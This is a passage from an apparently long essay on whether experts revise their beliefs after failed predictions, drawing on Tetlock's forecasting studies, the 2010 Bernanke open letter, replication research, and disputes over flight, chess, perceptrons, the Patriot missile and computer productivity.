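In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited sceptics and worriers, who said what they would believe if certain events happened by 2030. The fourth premise of the convergence argument is that people will keep to such statements and revise their views as far as the evidence warrants when the events happen. The best evidence on whether people do this comes from outside AI, where researchers have recorded experts' beliefs and later gone back to the same experts.

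### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock watched political advisers fail to foresee Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. Both groups explained what had happened without giving up much of what they believed. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", a situation in which people don't correct their views whatever happens.

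Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing that impression and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports that he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and that he had 82,361 forecasts from them by 2003. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) adds that most had a doctorate and that they averaged 12 years' experience. The experts typically estimated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. They barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a one-third chance, and they did worse than a rule that assumed recent trends would continue.

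Someone can forecast badly and still learn from the result, so Tetlock measured learning separately from accuracy. Before an event, he asked experts how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, how likely if a rival view was right, and how confident they were in their own view. By Bayes's rule, those answers determine how confident they should be once they know the outcome.

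Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her own view. She says an outcome has a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rival is right. If the outcome happens, the likelihood ratio for her view is 1/3, so her odds should fall from 4:1 to 4:3 and her confidence to 57%.

Tetlock found that how much experts' confidence actually dropped depended on how they thought. He divided them into "foxes", who draw on many ideas and tolerate ambiguity, and "hedgehogs", who interpret most things through one big theory. According to Collins, when an outcome surprised them, foxes made about 59% of the change in confidence that their own earlier answers required, and hedgehogs made 19%. The expert in the example would end at about 67% if she were a typical fox and 76% if she were a typical hedgehog. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident instead of less.

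These are serious failures because Tetlock compared the experts only with their own numbers, so an expert can't object that he interpreted the result using the wrong background assumptions. She can still object that the numbers summarized her views poorly, since the experts were filling in a long survey with little at stake and some of their answers were probably guesses. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, and someone who thinks she was right all along has no reason to update.

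Tetlock's study was also limited to controversial questions, so, as Econlib (2005) points out, it doesn't show that experts are overconfident about the core findings of their fields. Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) reports a different objection from the economist John Cochrane, who thinks nobody can do well at unconditional forecasts but hedgehogs are good at conditional ones, such as how much a big stimulus would change GDP. This is a fair criticism of the accuracy scores. It does less to excuse hedgehogs' failure to update, because Tetlock tested updating by asking people what followed from their own theories, and hedgehogs still did worse.

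### Four defences, and when they are right

Tetlock also recorded what experts said when their forecasts failed. He called their replies belief-system defences because experts used them to protect a larger view from a bad result. Four of these defences come up very often.

One defence is that the forecast's conditions were not met. In January 2009 Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, economists on the incoming Obama team, projected that US unemployment would peak at about 8% with a stimulus and 9% without one. Congress passed the stimulus, but unemployment reached 10%. The administration's defenders replied that Romer and Bernstein had assumed a healthier economy than the one Obama inherited.

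Another defense is that the predicted event almost happened. Some of Tetlock's experts had said in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power for years. After it fell, they were especially likely to believe that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded, and would have if the plotters had been more resolute and less drunk.

Tetlock wrote his book's opening chapter, "Quantifying the Unquantifiable," during the argument over Iraq's missing weapons of mass destruction, and it includes examples of two defenses of failed predictions. Some supporters of the 2003 invasion said searchers would still find the weapons if everyone was patient. Others admitted they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but said it was the right mistake to make, because underestimating him would have been more dangerous.

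A defence can also be correct. Romer and Bernstein's is one of the better ones, because the economy really was in much worse shape than anyone knew when they made their projection. The government first estimated that the economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and statisticians later revised that to more than 8%. The revision is convincing because it came from people with no stake in the forecast. It makes the high unemployment rate weak evidence that the stimulus failed, though it doesn't show that the stimulus worked.

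Some failed predictions really are near misses. In 1995 Quebec voted against sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%, so a forecaster who had given a Yes vote a 60% chance lost very little credibility. A forecaster who had said 99% can't use the same defence without admitting that he was overconfident, because he was almost certain about a vote that could easily have gone either way.

An expert who defends a failed prediction by saying "it will happen later" is usually right to keep expecting the event but wrong to remain as confident. Suppose she gave the event an 80% chance of happening within ten years, with the chance spread evenly over them. If five years pass without it, she should still think it more likely than not to happen in the remaining five, but her credence should have fallen to 67%. She could reasonably keep her original confidence only if she had said at the start that she expected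 the event near the end of the period.

Experts who use the right-mistake defence confuse a belief with a decision. Preparing for a 10% chance of a severe enough danger can be sensible even if the danger never appears, but that doesn't justify having said the chance was 90%. Tetlock tried to allow for this defence by adjusting the scoring to penalise errors less when they were in the direction a forecaster thought safer. Collins reports that none of these adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes.

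The most useful check on an excuse for a failed prediction is whether people accept it from their opponents. Tetlock's experts often said that their own near misses shouldn't count against them, but almost nobody said so about a rival's forecast. Members of the public do something similar. *When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened?* describes two experiments with 1,927 Americans, who blamed Presidents Trump and Biden more for an imagined catastrophe if they read that it had come close to happening. According to the paper, people pay more attention to how close a disaster came when they oppose the leader.

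By Lakatos's test, a defence deserves more patience if the forecaster named in advance the condition it relies on, or can say what else must be true if the defence is right. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose that rival schools negotiate reputational bets before the event, agreeing how much each will change its view under each outcome, and that "Lakatosian scorecards" give them a reason to honour those bets.

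### The letter to Ben Bernanke

On 15 November 2010, 23 economists, investors and writers published an open letter to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The Fed was about to buy bonds on a large scale to push down interest rates, a policy known as quantitative easing. *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, as reproduced by the Manhattan Institute, said that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" and that the signatories did not expect them to promote employment.

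The Fed went ahead. Four years later, inflation was still low and unemployment had fallen from 9.8% to 6.1%. Bloomberg News (2014) contacted the 23 signatories. Nine answered, and all who commented stood by the letter.

Their reasons match Tetlock's list closely. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said core inflation would go above 2%, though he didn't know when. He joked that clever forecasters never give both a number and a date. Geoffrey Wood, an emeritus professor in London, thought everything had turned out as expected, but that economists should be more cautious about timing. The historian Niall Ferguson pointed to an old blog post in which he had told readers to notice the word "risk" and the absence of a date.

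Other signatories said that the inflation had arrived, but in asset prices. James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, said there was plenty of it on Wall Street, and the analyst Richard Bove pointed to houses and bonds, which the consumer price index leaves out. The economist John Taylor replied that everything the letter warned of had happened, and that the recovery was the slowest ever.

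Some of these answers are better than others. The letter did warn that the policy could distort financial markets, so Grant and Bove were raising a concern that was already in it. Taylor could also fairly ask for evidence that quantitative easing had reduced unemployment, since the fall alone doesn't prove it. But readers in 2010 would have understood "inflation" to mean rising consumer prices, and a prediction that any rise in any price could confirm would have been of little use to them.

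Uneasy Money's *Just How Infamous Was that Infamous Open Letter to Bernanke?* (2014) reports that the fund manager Cliff Asness, another signatory, made the same argument about risk as Ferguson. The Big Questions' *Letters and Numbers* (2014) called Asness's essay "terrific". Both men are right that a warning can be sound even if the danger never comes, but low inflation should still have made them slightly less confident in their theory. Suppose their theory gave high inflation a 30% chance and the Fed's gave it 10%. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should have given the signatories' theory about a 44% chance of being right after inflation stayed low. That is a small change, but none of the nine reported one.

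US inflation eventually passed 9%, in June 2022. By then the Fed had bought far more bonds, the government had spent trillions on pandemic relief, and supply chains had broken down. A signatory could count this as the inflation Holtz-Eakin predicted, and a critic could call it a different event with different causes. Because the letter gave no date or amount, readers can't tell from it who is right.

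The case shows experts failing to revise in public, but it is weaker evidence about experts in general. People who sign open letters are probably more certain than their colleagues to begin with. Fourteen signatories did not give Bloomberg an interview, and any who had privately changed their minds had good reason to avoid one. More than seven years after the letter, Equitable Growth, a hostile critic, still knew of no signatory who had apologised or reported a rethink, but it would not have known about private doubts either.

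### Do facts make people dig in?

Psychologists have tested for stubbornness under more controlled conditions. In the best-known experiment, published as *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. The researchers swapped the studies' methods for half the students, so that neither conclusion always came with the better method.

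The students judged the evidence by whether they agreed with its conclusion. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that favoured deterrence about three points more convincing than the other study, while opponents rated it about two points less convincing. After reading the same mixed evidence, both groups said their views had become more extreme.

The first result has held up better than the second. The students had reported how much they thought their views had changed, rather than having their views measured before and after. When Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, they again found that people favoured studies that supported their views and reported becoming more extreme, but direct measurements of their attitudes did not show the two sides moving apart. Favouring a study that supports your view isn't always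 a mistake, because if you already have good evidence for a claim, a study that contradicts it is more likely than usual to contain an error.

A stronger claim is that correcting people can backfire, making them surer of the belief being corrected. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservative students who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. The finding became famous, partly because it seemed to explain much about politics.

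Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tried to reproduce the backfire effect on a much larger scale. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), they gave more than 10,100 people corrections on 52 political issues where backfire should have been most likely. They found no correction that reliably caused it, and people generally moved towards the facts. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), which covered gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock likewise found that people who disliked the evidence still tended to move in its direction.

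So most people don't hold a belief more strongly after seeing unwelcome facts that contradict it. This supports the fourth premise but doesn't establish it, because people can revise their beliefs in the right direction but by far too little, as Tetlock's foxes did. These experiments also tested students and members of the public, who had no published record to protect and usually no special knowledge of the subject.

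### Psychologists and the replications

The best direct test of experts comes from psychology. During the 2010s, teams of psychologists repeated well-known experiments with much larger samples, and many of the original effects shrank or vanished. Alex McDiarmid, Alexa Tullett and colleagues used four of these projects for *Psychologists Update Their Beliefs About Effect Sizes After Replication Studies* (2021). Before the results came out, they asked research psychologists how large they thought various effects were and how they would respond to possible results. They asked the same people again after the projects had finished.

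The psychologists did revise their beliefs, and by as much as they had predicted. They revised less than a Bayesian model said they should if they trusted the replications. An invented example shows how large the required change can be. Suppose a psychologist expects an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, give or take 0.2, and a large replication finds 0.05, give or take 0.05. Bayes's rule weights each figure by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its margin:

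(25 × 0.4 + 400 × 0.05) ÷ (25 + 400) ≈ 0.07

The replication gets 16 times as much weight as the earlier belief, so the psychologist's new estimate should be very close to the replication's result. Someone who moves to 0.2 has conceded a lot, but their estimate is still nearly three times as large as it should be.

McDiarmid and colleagues also looked for defensive reasoning and found less of it than Tetlock had. Psychologists were no more critical of a replication when criticising it would have protected their existing beliefs. Those with a personal investment in an effect showed no sign of updating less than others. People who scored higher on intellectual humility updated slightly more.

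Tetlock's experts changed their views less than their own earlier answers required, while the psychologists changed theirs as much as they had said they would. The difference may lie in the questions more than the people. A replication produces a number that bears directly on the disputed effect, and the teams publish their methods before collecting data, so it is hard to claim afterwards that the conditions weren't met. A coup or a recession, by contrast, happens once, in circumstances nobody chose. The psychologists had also spent years arguing about whether their field was too slow to correct itself, which may have made them unusually willing to show that they could. Even so, they changed their views less than they should have according to the model.

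### One funeral at a time

Experts as a group can change their view even if no individual does. The physicist Max Planck thought this was normal, writing in his autobiography that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are persuaded.

In a field of 100 experts, 20 might accept a new theory and 80 reject it. If 40 of the opponents retire and 40 newcomers who accept the theory replace them, acceptance rises from 20% to 60% though nobody has changed their mind. Surveys of the field before and after would find the same rise if 40 opponents had changed their minds instead, so researchers have to follow the same people over time to tell which happened.

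In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond used the reception of Charles Darwin's theory to test Max Planck's claim that new theories win mainly because their opponents die. They examined 67 British scientists who were adults when *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859, and recorded whether and when each accepted that species evolve. About three quarters had done so within ten years, too fast for deaths to be the main cause. Those who held out were older on average, as Planck would have expected, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. That corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.3, so a scientist's age was a weak guide to his opinion.

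The study measured whether scientists accepted evolution, the easier half of Darwin's theory. Many who did still rejected natural selection, his explanation of how evolution happens, so some of the conversions were partial. The dispute moved from whether evolution happens to how, and biologists argued about that into the twentieth century.

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found evidence closer to Planck's idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar specialities whose leading scientists were still alive. After an eminent scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field, while other scientists published 8 to 9% more on average. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and a disproportionate share of their papers became highly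 cited.

This shows that a leading scientist's presence can keep outsiders away from a field. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers, so their result doesn't show that the scientist was wrong or that any opponent refused to change his mind. Hull's result is about what individuals accept rather than who takes part in a field, so the two can both be right. Most scientists may update on strong evidence while the direction of research still depends on who is in charge.

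The convergence argument is about individuals revising their views, so a consensus produced by turnover doesn't support it. Turnover can produce one even while the older experts are still alive. If a field doubles in size within a few years, newcomers can change the majority view even if no established expert has changed their mind.

### Reputation, employment and loyalty

Experts may hold on to failed predictions because admitting an error could damage their reputation. The same risk gives them a reason to be vague from the start. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that one of the main obstacles to scoring pundits would be finding any who were willing to make claims clear enough to test.

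But reputation can't be the whole explanation. Tetlock's experts faced no public shaming for their answers, and they defended themselves anyway. Some may have been protecting their self-image. To measure the effect of reputation, researchers could ask the same experts for their credences twice, once privately and once for publication, in random order. If the private credences moved further than the published ones after a failed forecast, reputation would explain the difference.

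A forecaster's job can reward stubbornness even when everyone behaves sensibly. Adrian Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank's clients. The clients wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one, so they talked to several balanced forecasters, or foxes, and also to a committed optimist and a committed pessimist. Tschoegl and Armstrong explain that a pessimist who drifts towards the consensus becomes a "redundant" fox, and that clients ignore anyone who admits he doesn't believe his own forecast. To keep their attention, the pessimist therefore has to hold an extreme view sincerely and often be wrong.

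Employers who pay for accuracy might have moderate forecasters because the job changes people's views or because they hire people who are already moderate. If the job changes their views, forecasters should become more moderate after they start working for such an employer, rather than staying as they were. The same comparison would be informative for AI researchers who leave the companies that build the systems, if someone had recorded their probability estimates before they left.

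Loyalty to a group is harder to isolate, because people in the same camp usually share a theory as well. News and Old (2011) quotes a review by the critic Louis Menand, who credits the judge Richard Posner with the idea that many public intellectuals offer "solidarity goods", predictions meant to make allies feel good. On this account, a failed prediction does its author little harm because the audience never valued it for its accuracy, while a retraction would take away the good feeling it gave them.

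Partisanship may have influenced the Bernanke letter. Dartmouth (2010) notes that its signatories included former Republican officials, who were criticising the Fed under a Democratic president. But George W. Bush, a Republican, had first chosen Bernanke, and an economist who sincerely thought that buying bonds causes inflation would have signed whoever was in office. Better evidence would come from the same people's reactions to similar policies under the other party, or from an experiment in which economists judged the same proposal with sponsors from different parties. If their inflation forecasts changed with the sponsor's party, a shared theory couldn't explain the change.

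## Earlier technical disputes after the technology arrived

The experts who signed the Bernanke letter argued about prices, and Tetlock's experts mostly argued about politics. Scientists and engineers have had disputes more like the one about AI, in which some doubted a machine and others then built it. The disputes over powered flight, computer chess, neural networks, missile defence, office computers and the year-2000 bug together test all four premises of the convergence argument. In most of these disputes, people settled one question and went on arguing about another.

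### Powered flight

Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous scientists in America, argued in a September 1901 magazine article, *Is the Airship Coming?*, that a flying machine probably couldn't carry a person. If you double every dimension of a machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. Small machines therefore have the advantage. Newcomb expected the first successful one to be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a man would take a new metal or a new force.

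The geometry is right, but it doesn't set a size at which flight becomes impossible. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine doubled in size can still fly if it goes about 1.4 times as fast. That takes roughly 11 times the power, while the machine weighs only eight times as much. A larger machine therefore needs an engine with more power for its weight, and Newcomb hadn't shown that nobody could build one. He also hedged, writing in October 1903 that the twentieth century was quite likely to discover natural forces that would let people fly between continents faster than birds (quoted in Today in Science History).

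Orville and Wilbur Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, flew with an ordinary petrol engine two months later. By October 1905 they could stay up for 38 minutes and cover 24 miles, circling a cow pasture beside a railway. Hardly anyone believed it. *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, by Kelly, describes how a dozen or so reporters came to the pasture in 1904 on a day when the engine ran badly and the wind was too weak. One or two came back the next day, but the engine failed again and no reporter ever returned. Passengers who saw the flights from trams called at a Dayton newspaper to ask why it never mentioned them. "We just didn't believe it," its city editor told Kelly years later. The first magazine editor to recognise that people could fly published a beekeeping magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*. Kelly was the Wrights' authorised biographer and enjoys making fun of the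 doubters, but he includes himself among them because he was a young reporter nearby and never went to look.

In January 1906, Scientific American doubted the Wright brothers' flights on the grounds that American reporters, who would climb down a chimney for a story, would surely have found out about them and published them (quoted in Historic Wings' *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, 2016). The reporters' silence would have been strong evidence if they had judged the matter for themselves, but they had kept quiet because they too thought flight was impossible. Their silence therefore gave almost no reason for doubt beyond the general disbelief.

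The magazine then wrote to seventeen people who the Wrights said had seen them fly. Eleven answered, and in April Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) accepted that the flights had happened. Many others, especially in France, still doubted it. They couldn't easily check, because the Wrights spent 1906 and 1907 negotiating sales and didn't fly.

The doubts ended in August 1908, when Wilbur Wright began flying in public near Le Mans. Within a week, The Spectator (1908) reported that French observers, who had generally disbelieved the American reports, enthusiastically admitted that he was ahead of everyone. He flew figures of eight and nearly always landed where he had started, and spectators could return another day to see him repeat the flights.

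By September 1908 Newcomb too had changed his mind and accepted that people could fly, but he argued that flight would never be of much practical use. According to The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908), he said that an aeroplane would fall if its engine stopped, and that an airship would have to be half a mile long to compete with ocean steamers. He had already doubted the usefulness of flight in 1901, for some of the same reasons, so this objection was not new. His second forecast was also wrong, though it took much longer to fail. Air passengers across the Atlantic did not outnumber sea passengers until the late 1950s.

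People still argue about who flew first. Some credit Gustave Whitehead, a German immigrant in Connecticut, with flights in 1901. Scientific American later examined and rejected the claim, partly because the hops that contemporaries described were not controlled, sustained or powered. Until 1942, the Smithsonian Institution held that a machine built by its own former head, Samuel Langley, had been capable of flight before the Wrights' was. Langley's machine had crashed on both its attempts in 1903, and it is much harder to agree on whether a crashed machine could have flown than to recognize flight when it happens.

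### Computer chess

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus ridiculed such optimism. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that people rely on three abilities that digital computers lack: being dimly aware of things outside the focus of their attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. Computer chess seemed to support him. Braun (2017), in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*, reports that a program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960 and that five years later no program could yet beat an amateur.

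In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game of chess to a program called Mac Hack. Braun, a chess coach who has reviewed the moves, thinks Dreyfus was a beginner, so the game showed little about how good programs were. Dreyfus's opponents still enjoyed his loss. One of them, Seymour Papert of MIT, mocked him in a draft reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, for also arguing that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

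Simon's prediction came true thirty years late, on 11 May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov suspected that people had helped the machine, and IBM turned down a rematch, so one match might have left room for doubt. But over the next decade programs that ran on ordinary computers became stronger than any human, and anyone who still had doubts could buy one and play against it.

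The argument then turned to what Deep Blue's win meant. Van Gelder (1997) pointed out in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* that people already lost to machines at games thousands of times a day, so the worldwide headlines about this defeat needed explaining. Dreyfus and the philosopher Daniel Dennett debated whether the win proved that AI had succeeded. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, which no human does, and showed that a machine could beat the world champion without Dreyfus's three abilities. Sceptics who then lost interest in chess became the standard example of the AI effect.

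Dreyfus held his larger position before he lost. In 1964 he concluded that programs which solved particular problems gave no insight into intelligence itself, according to Brey (2001). In 2007 he said of his old opponents, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." He had a point, since by then few researchers hoped, as Simon had, to build a mind out of explicit rules. But he had also written in 1965 that most further progress would need computers of an entirely different sort, for which the only prototype was the brain. The systems that have since succeeded are loosely modelled on the brain but run on digital computers, so both his admirers and his critics can cite them in support of their views.

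### Perceptrons

Researchers had been trying to imitate the brain since the 1950s, and by about 1970 most of them thought the attempt had failed. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was a simple neural network that learned to sort its inputs into two classes. Each input was on (1) or off (0). The machine multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results, and fired if the total was above a threshold. It learned by adjusting the weights.

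In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron can't learn certain tasks. The simplest is firing when exactly one of two inputs is on.

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the machine must not fire, so *t* is at least 0.
- With only the first on, it must fire, so *a* is greater than *t*.
- With only the second on, it must fire, so *b* is greater than *t*.
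- With both on, the total is *a* + *b*, which is greater than 2*t* and therefore greater than *t*. The machine fires when it shouldn't.

This proof is undisputed, but it covers only machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network with a middle layer can do the task easily. One middle unit fires if either input is on, another fires if both are, and the output unit fires if the first does and the second doesn't. In 1969 nobody had a good way to train such a network, and Minsky and Papert suspected, without proof, that extra layers wouldn't help much.

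AI researchers later told a history that treated the two men's suspicion as part of their proof. In this version, the two had shown that progress with neural networks was impossible, so researchers had to abandon the approach. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this account became authoritative because a rival approach succeeded. This was symbolic AI, which used explicit rules and whose researchers had won control of money and positions. Specialists had in fact interpreted the results in several ways. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the official history to fit the revival.

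The revival of neural networks owed much to back-propagation, a method for calculating how much each weight in a layered network contributed to an error and adjusting the weight to reduce it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986. Many researchers still preferred other methods until 2012, when a network built by Hinton and two students won a public image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Other teams could test their networks on the same pictures, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

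The researchers in Olazaran's account may have been right in 1970 to work on something other than neural networks, because their computers were far too slow for the networks that later succeeded. But the conclusion they agreed on went further than their evidence. The theorem ruled out only the simplest design, and no number of failures could prove the task impossible, since one working machine would be enough to show that it could be done. If AI experts now agree that some method will never produce a certain ability, they could be making the same mistake.

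### The Patriot missile

In early 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, which were defended by American Patriot missiles. This was the first use of a defence against ballistic missiles in combat. Television viewers saw explosions in the night sky, and President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, but estimates of the success rate later fell.

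| Estimate by | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| US Army | March 1991 | 96% success |
| US Army | May 1991 | 69% success |
| US Army | April 1992 | 59% success |
| GAO, the auditor that works for Congress | September 1992 | strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements, weaker evidence in another 16% |
| Israeli military studies, as journalists and officials later described them | 1992–1996 | at most one or two warheads destroyed over Israel |
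| Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT | 1993 and later | no warheads destroyed in 27–29 engagements |

Most of these figures come from *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), the work of an American Physical Society panel. The GAO figures come from GAO's second *Operation Desert Storm* report (1992). That April, GAO had told Congress that the project manager's own documents didn't support his claim of 70% success.

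The estimates differ partly because people counted different things. There were about 44 engagements, in each of which one or more Patriots were fired at a Scud. In its final study, the Army counted 22 "warhead kills", in which a Patriot destroyed the warhead, and four "mission kills", in which it knocked the warhead off course or weakened the explosion. Together these make up the 59%. In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch discuss what Bush had meant by "intercepted". An Army general told Congress that it meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky, so a complete miss could count as an interception.

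The Army also had very little data. Crews didn't normally attach recorders to the Patriot's control units, apparently because someone feared that the recorders would make the system malfunction. In Saudi Arabia, one engineer examined the sites of about a third of the engagements, but he arrived days or weeks later, by which time people had often filled in the craters. The Army counted a lack of known damage on the ground as evidence of success. The Patriot's displays were also weak evidence, because the system would record a kill even if the missile exploded at six times the maximum distance at which it could do any harm.

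Postol and Lewis used news footage instead. A television camera takes 30 frames a second, and a Scud falling at 2 km a second moves about 70 m between frames, while a Patriot had to explode within 5 to 10 m of it. The footage therefore can't show that a Patriot hit, but it can show that one missed badly. They measured the distance from the Scud to the centre of the explosion in the first frame where the explosion appeared, and called the attempt a clear miss only if this was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. Because the explosion could have happened up to one frame earlier, the Scud might have been one frame's movement closer when the Patriot exploded, but it was still at least 140 m or so away. When the missiles meet head-on, filming from an angle shortens both distances by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same.

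They also followed the leading object down to the ground. The best footage showed its whole descent in ten engagements. A flash followed in nine of them, and the warhead in the tenth was a known dud. Critics suggested that the flashes were burning fuel, or that the object wasn't the warhead. The panel replied that fuel tanks fall much more slowly than warheads, and it found most of the other objections weak too.

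The two sets of scores can't both be right. The Army's final study allows for only 18 failures in the whole war, but Postol and Lewis found at least 26 in the part caught on camera. Even the 19 failures with the best evidence on the ground are one more than the Army's study allows. The panel hadn't measured the tapes itself, but it thought another analysis would be extremely unlikely to overturn the finding that the Patriot had performed very poorly. It recommended that the Army release its score for each Scud so that people could compare the two lists, but those scores were still secret in 1999.

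In *Placebo Defense*, Mitchell (2000) accuses Pentagon officials of a programme of deliberate deception. Some of them certainly had an interest in defending the weapon, and the office that ran the Patriot programme produced the Army's studies, with technical help from the manufacturer. But a system that recorded misses as kills could also have misled honest people.

### When experts dispute the test

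In *A clean kill?*, Collins and Pinch (2009) use the Patriot story as an example of what the sociologist Harry Collins had earlier called the experimenter's regress. People usually judge whether a test worked by whether it gave the right result. That reasoning is circular when they disagree about what the right result is.

In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had used large aluminium bars to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists built bars and detected nothing. What a good detector should find depended on whether waves as strong as Weber's existed. If they did, the critics' detectors were faulty, and if they didn't, Weber's was. Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, recalls arguing that repeating the experiment couldn't settle the matter by itself, because nobody could tell whether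 the people repeating it had done so competently.

By 1975, though, physicists agreed that Weber hadn't supported his claim, according to Nautilus, which maintains that the critics' results were far more credible. Weber had once reported matching signals in two recordings that turned out to have been made four hours apart. A reader can recognize this error without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. Weber never accepted the physicists' conclusion and kept working on the subject.

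Physicists can also calibrate a detector by feeding it an artificial signal of known strength. This breaks the circle if everyone agrees that the artificial signal resembles a real one. The team running LIGO, a much more sensitive pair of detectors, once had a few members secretly insert a fake signal to test whether the others would find it, and the others did. When LIGO detected a real gravitational wave in 2015, physicists accepted it within months.

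Calibration would have helped less with the Patriot missile. Engineers knew from controlled tests how close it had to get to a target, but the Iraqi Scuds often broke up as they fell and surrounded the warhead with debris, unlike the targets the missile was designed for. Tests of AI systems have a similar weakness. If a model fails to build a cyberweapon, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. Researchers can deliberately train a flaw into a model and check whether a test finds it, but a sceptic may doubt that natural flaws look like artificial ones.

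### Computers and productivity

In 1987, when nobody doubted that computers worked, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had been buying computers for two decades, yet American productivity, or output per hour of work, had grown more slowly than before.

Economists suggested that computers were still too small a share of all equipment to matter, that statisticians were missing improvements in quality, or that firms needed time to reorganise, as factories had with electricity. Then productivity growth roughly doubled in the second half of the 1990s. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, had calculated in 1994 that computers contributed little to growth, but in 2000 they attributed about two thirds of the acceleration to information technology. Solow, too, said you could now see computers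 in the statistics.

The agreement was only partial, as some economists gave more of the credit to competition, particularly among large retailers. Productivity growth slowed again from the mid-2000s. In the 2010s it was about 1.5% a year, roughly half its earlier rate, according to Syverson (2026). Computers kept improving during the slowdown, so their improvement alone couldn't sustain the faster growth, however much it had contributed in the 1990s.

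The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have bet on whether AI will bring another productivity boom. Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the study of young workers and payrolls, expects one, and Gordon doesn't. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, in the newsletter geekway, Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in US private nonfarm business grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, or about 19% over the whole period.

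Recent figures support his view. Productivity rose by 2.7% in 2024, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), and he estimates that it rose by about the same in 2025. He told Fortune (2026) that the economy was moving from investing in AI to harvesting the results, but that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

The estimate for 2025 depends partly on a revision that lowered the figure for job growth by about 403,000 while output stayed strong. Producing the same output with fewer workers means higher productivity. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* adds that some of the economic growth may come from building data centres rather than using AI, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns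 that the Congressional Budget Office has already begun to count on gains from AI in its forecasts. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, but they find only "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is the kind of technology that raises growth, and they expect the effect to come in the future.

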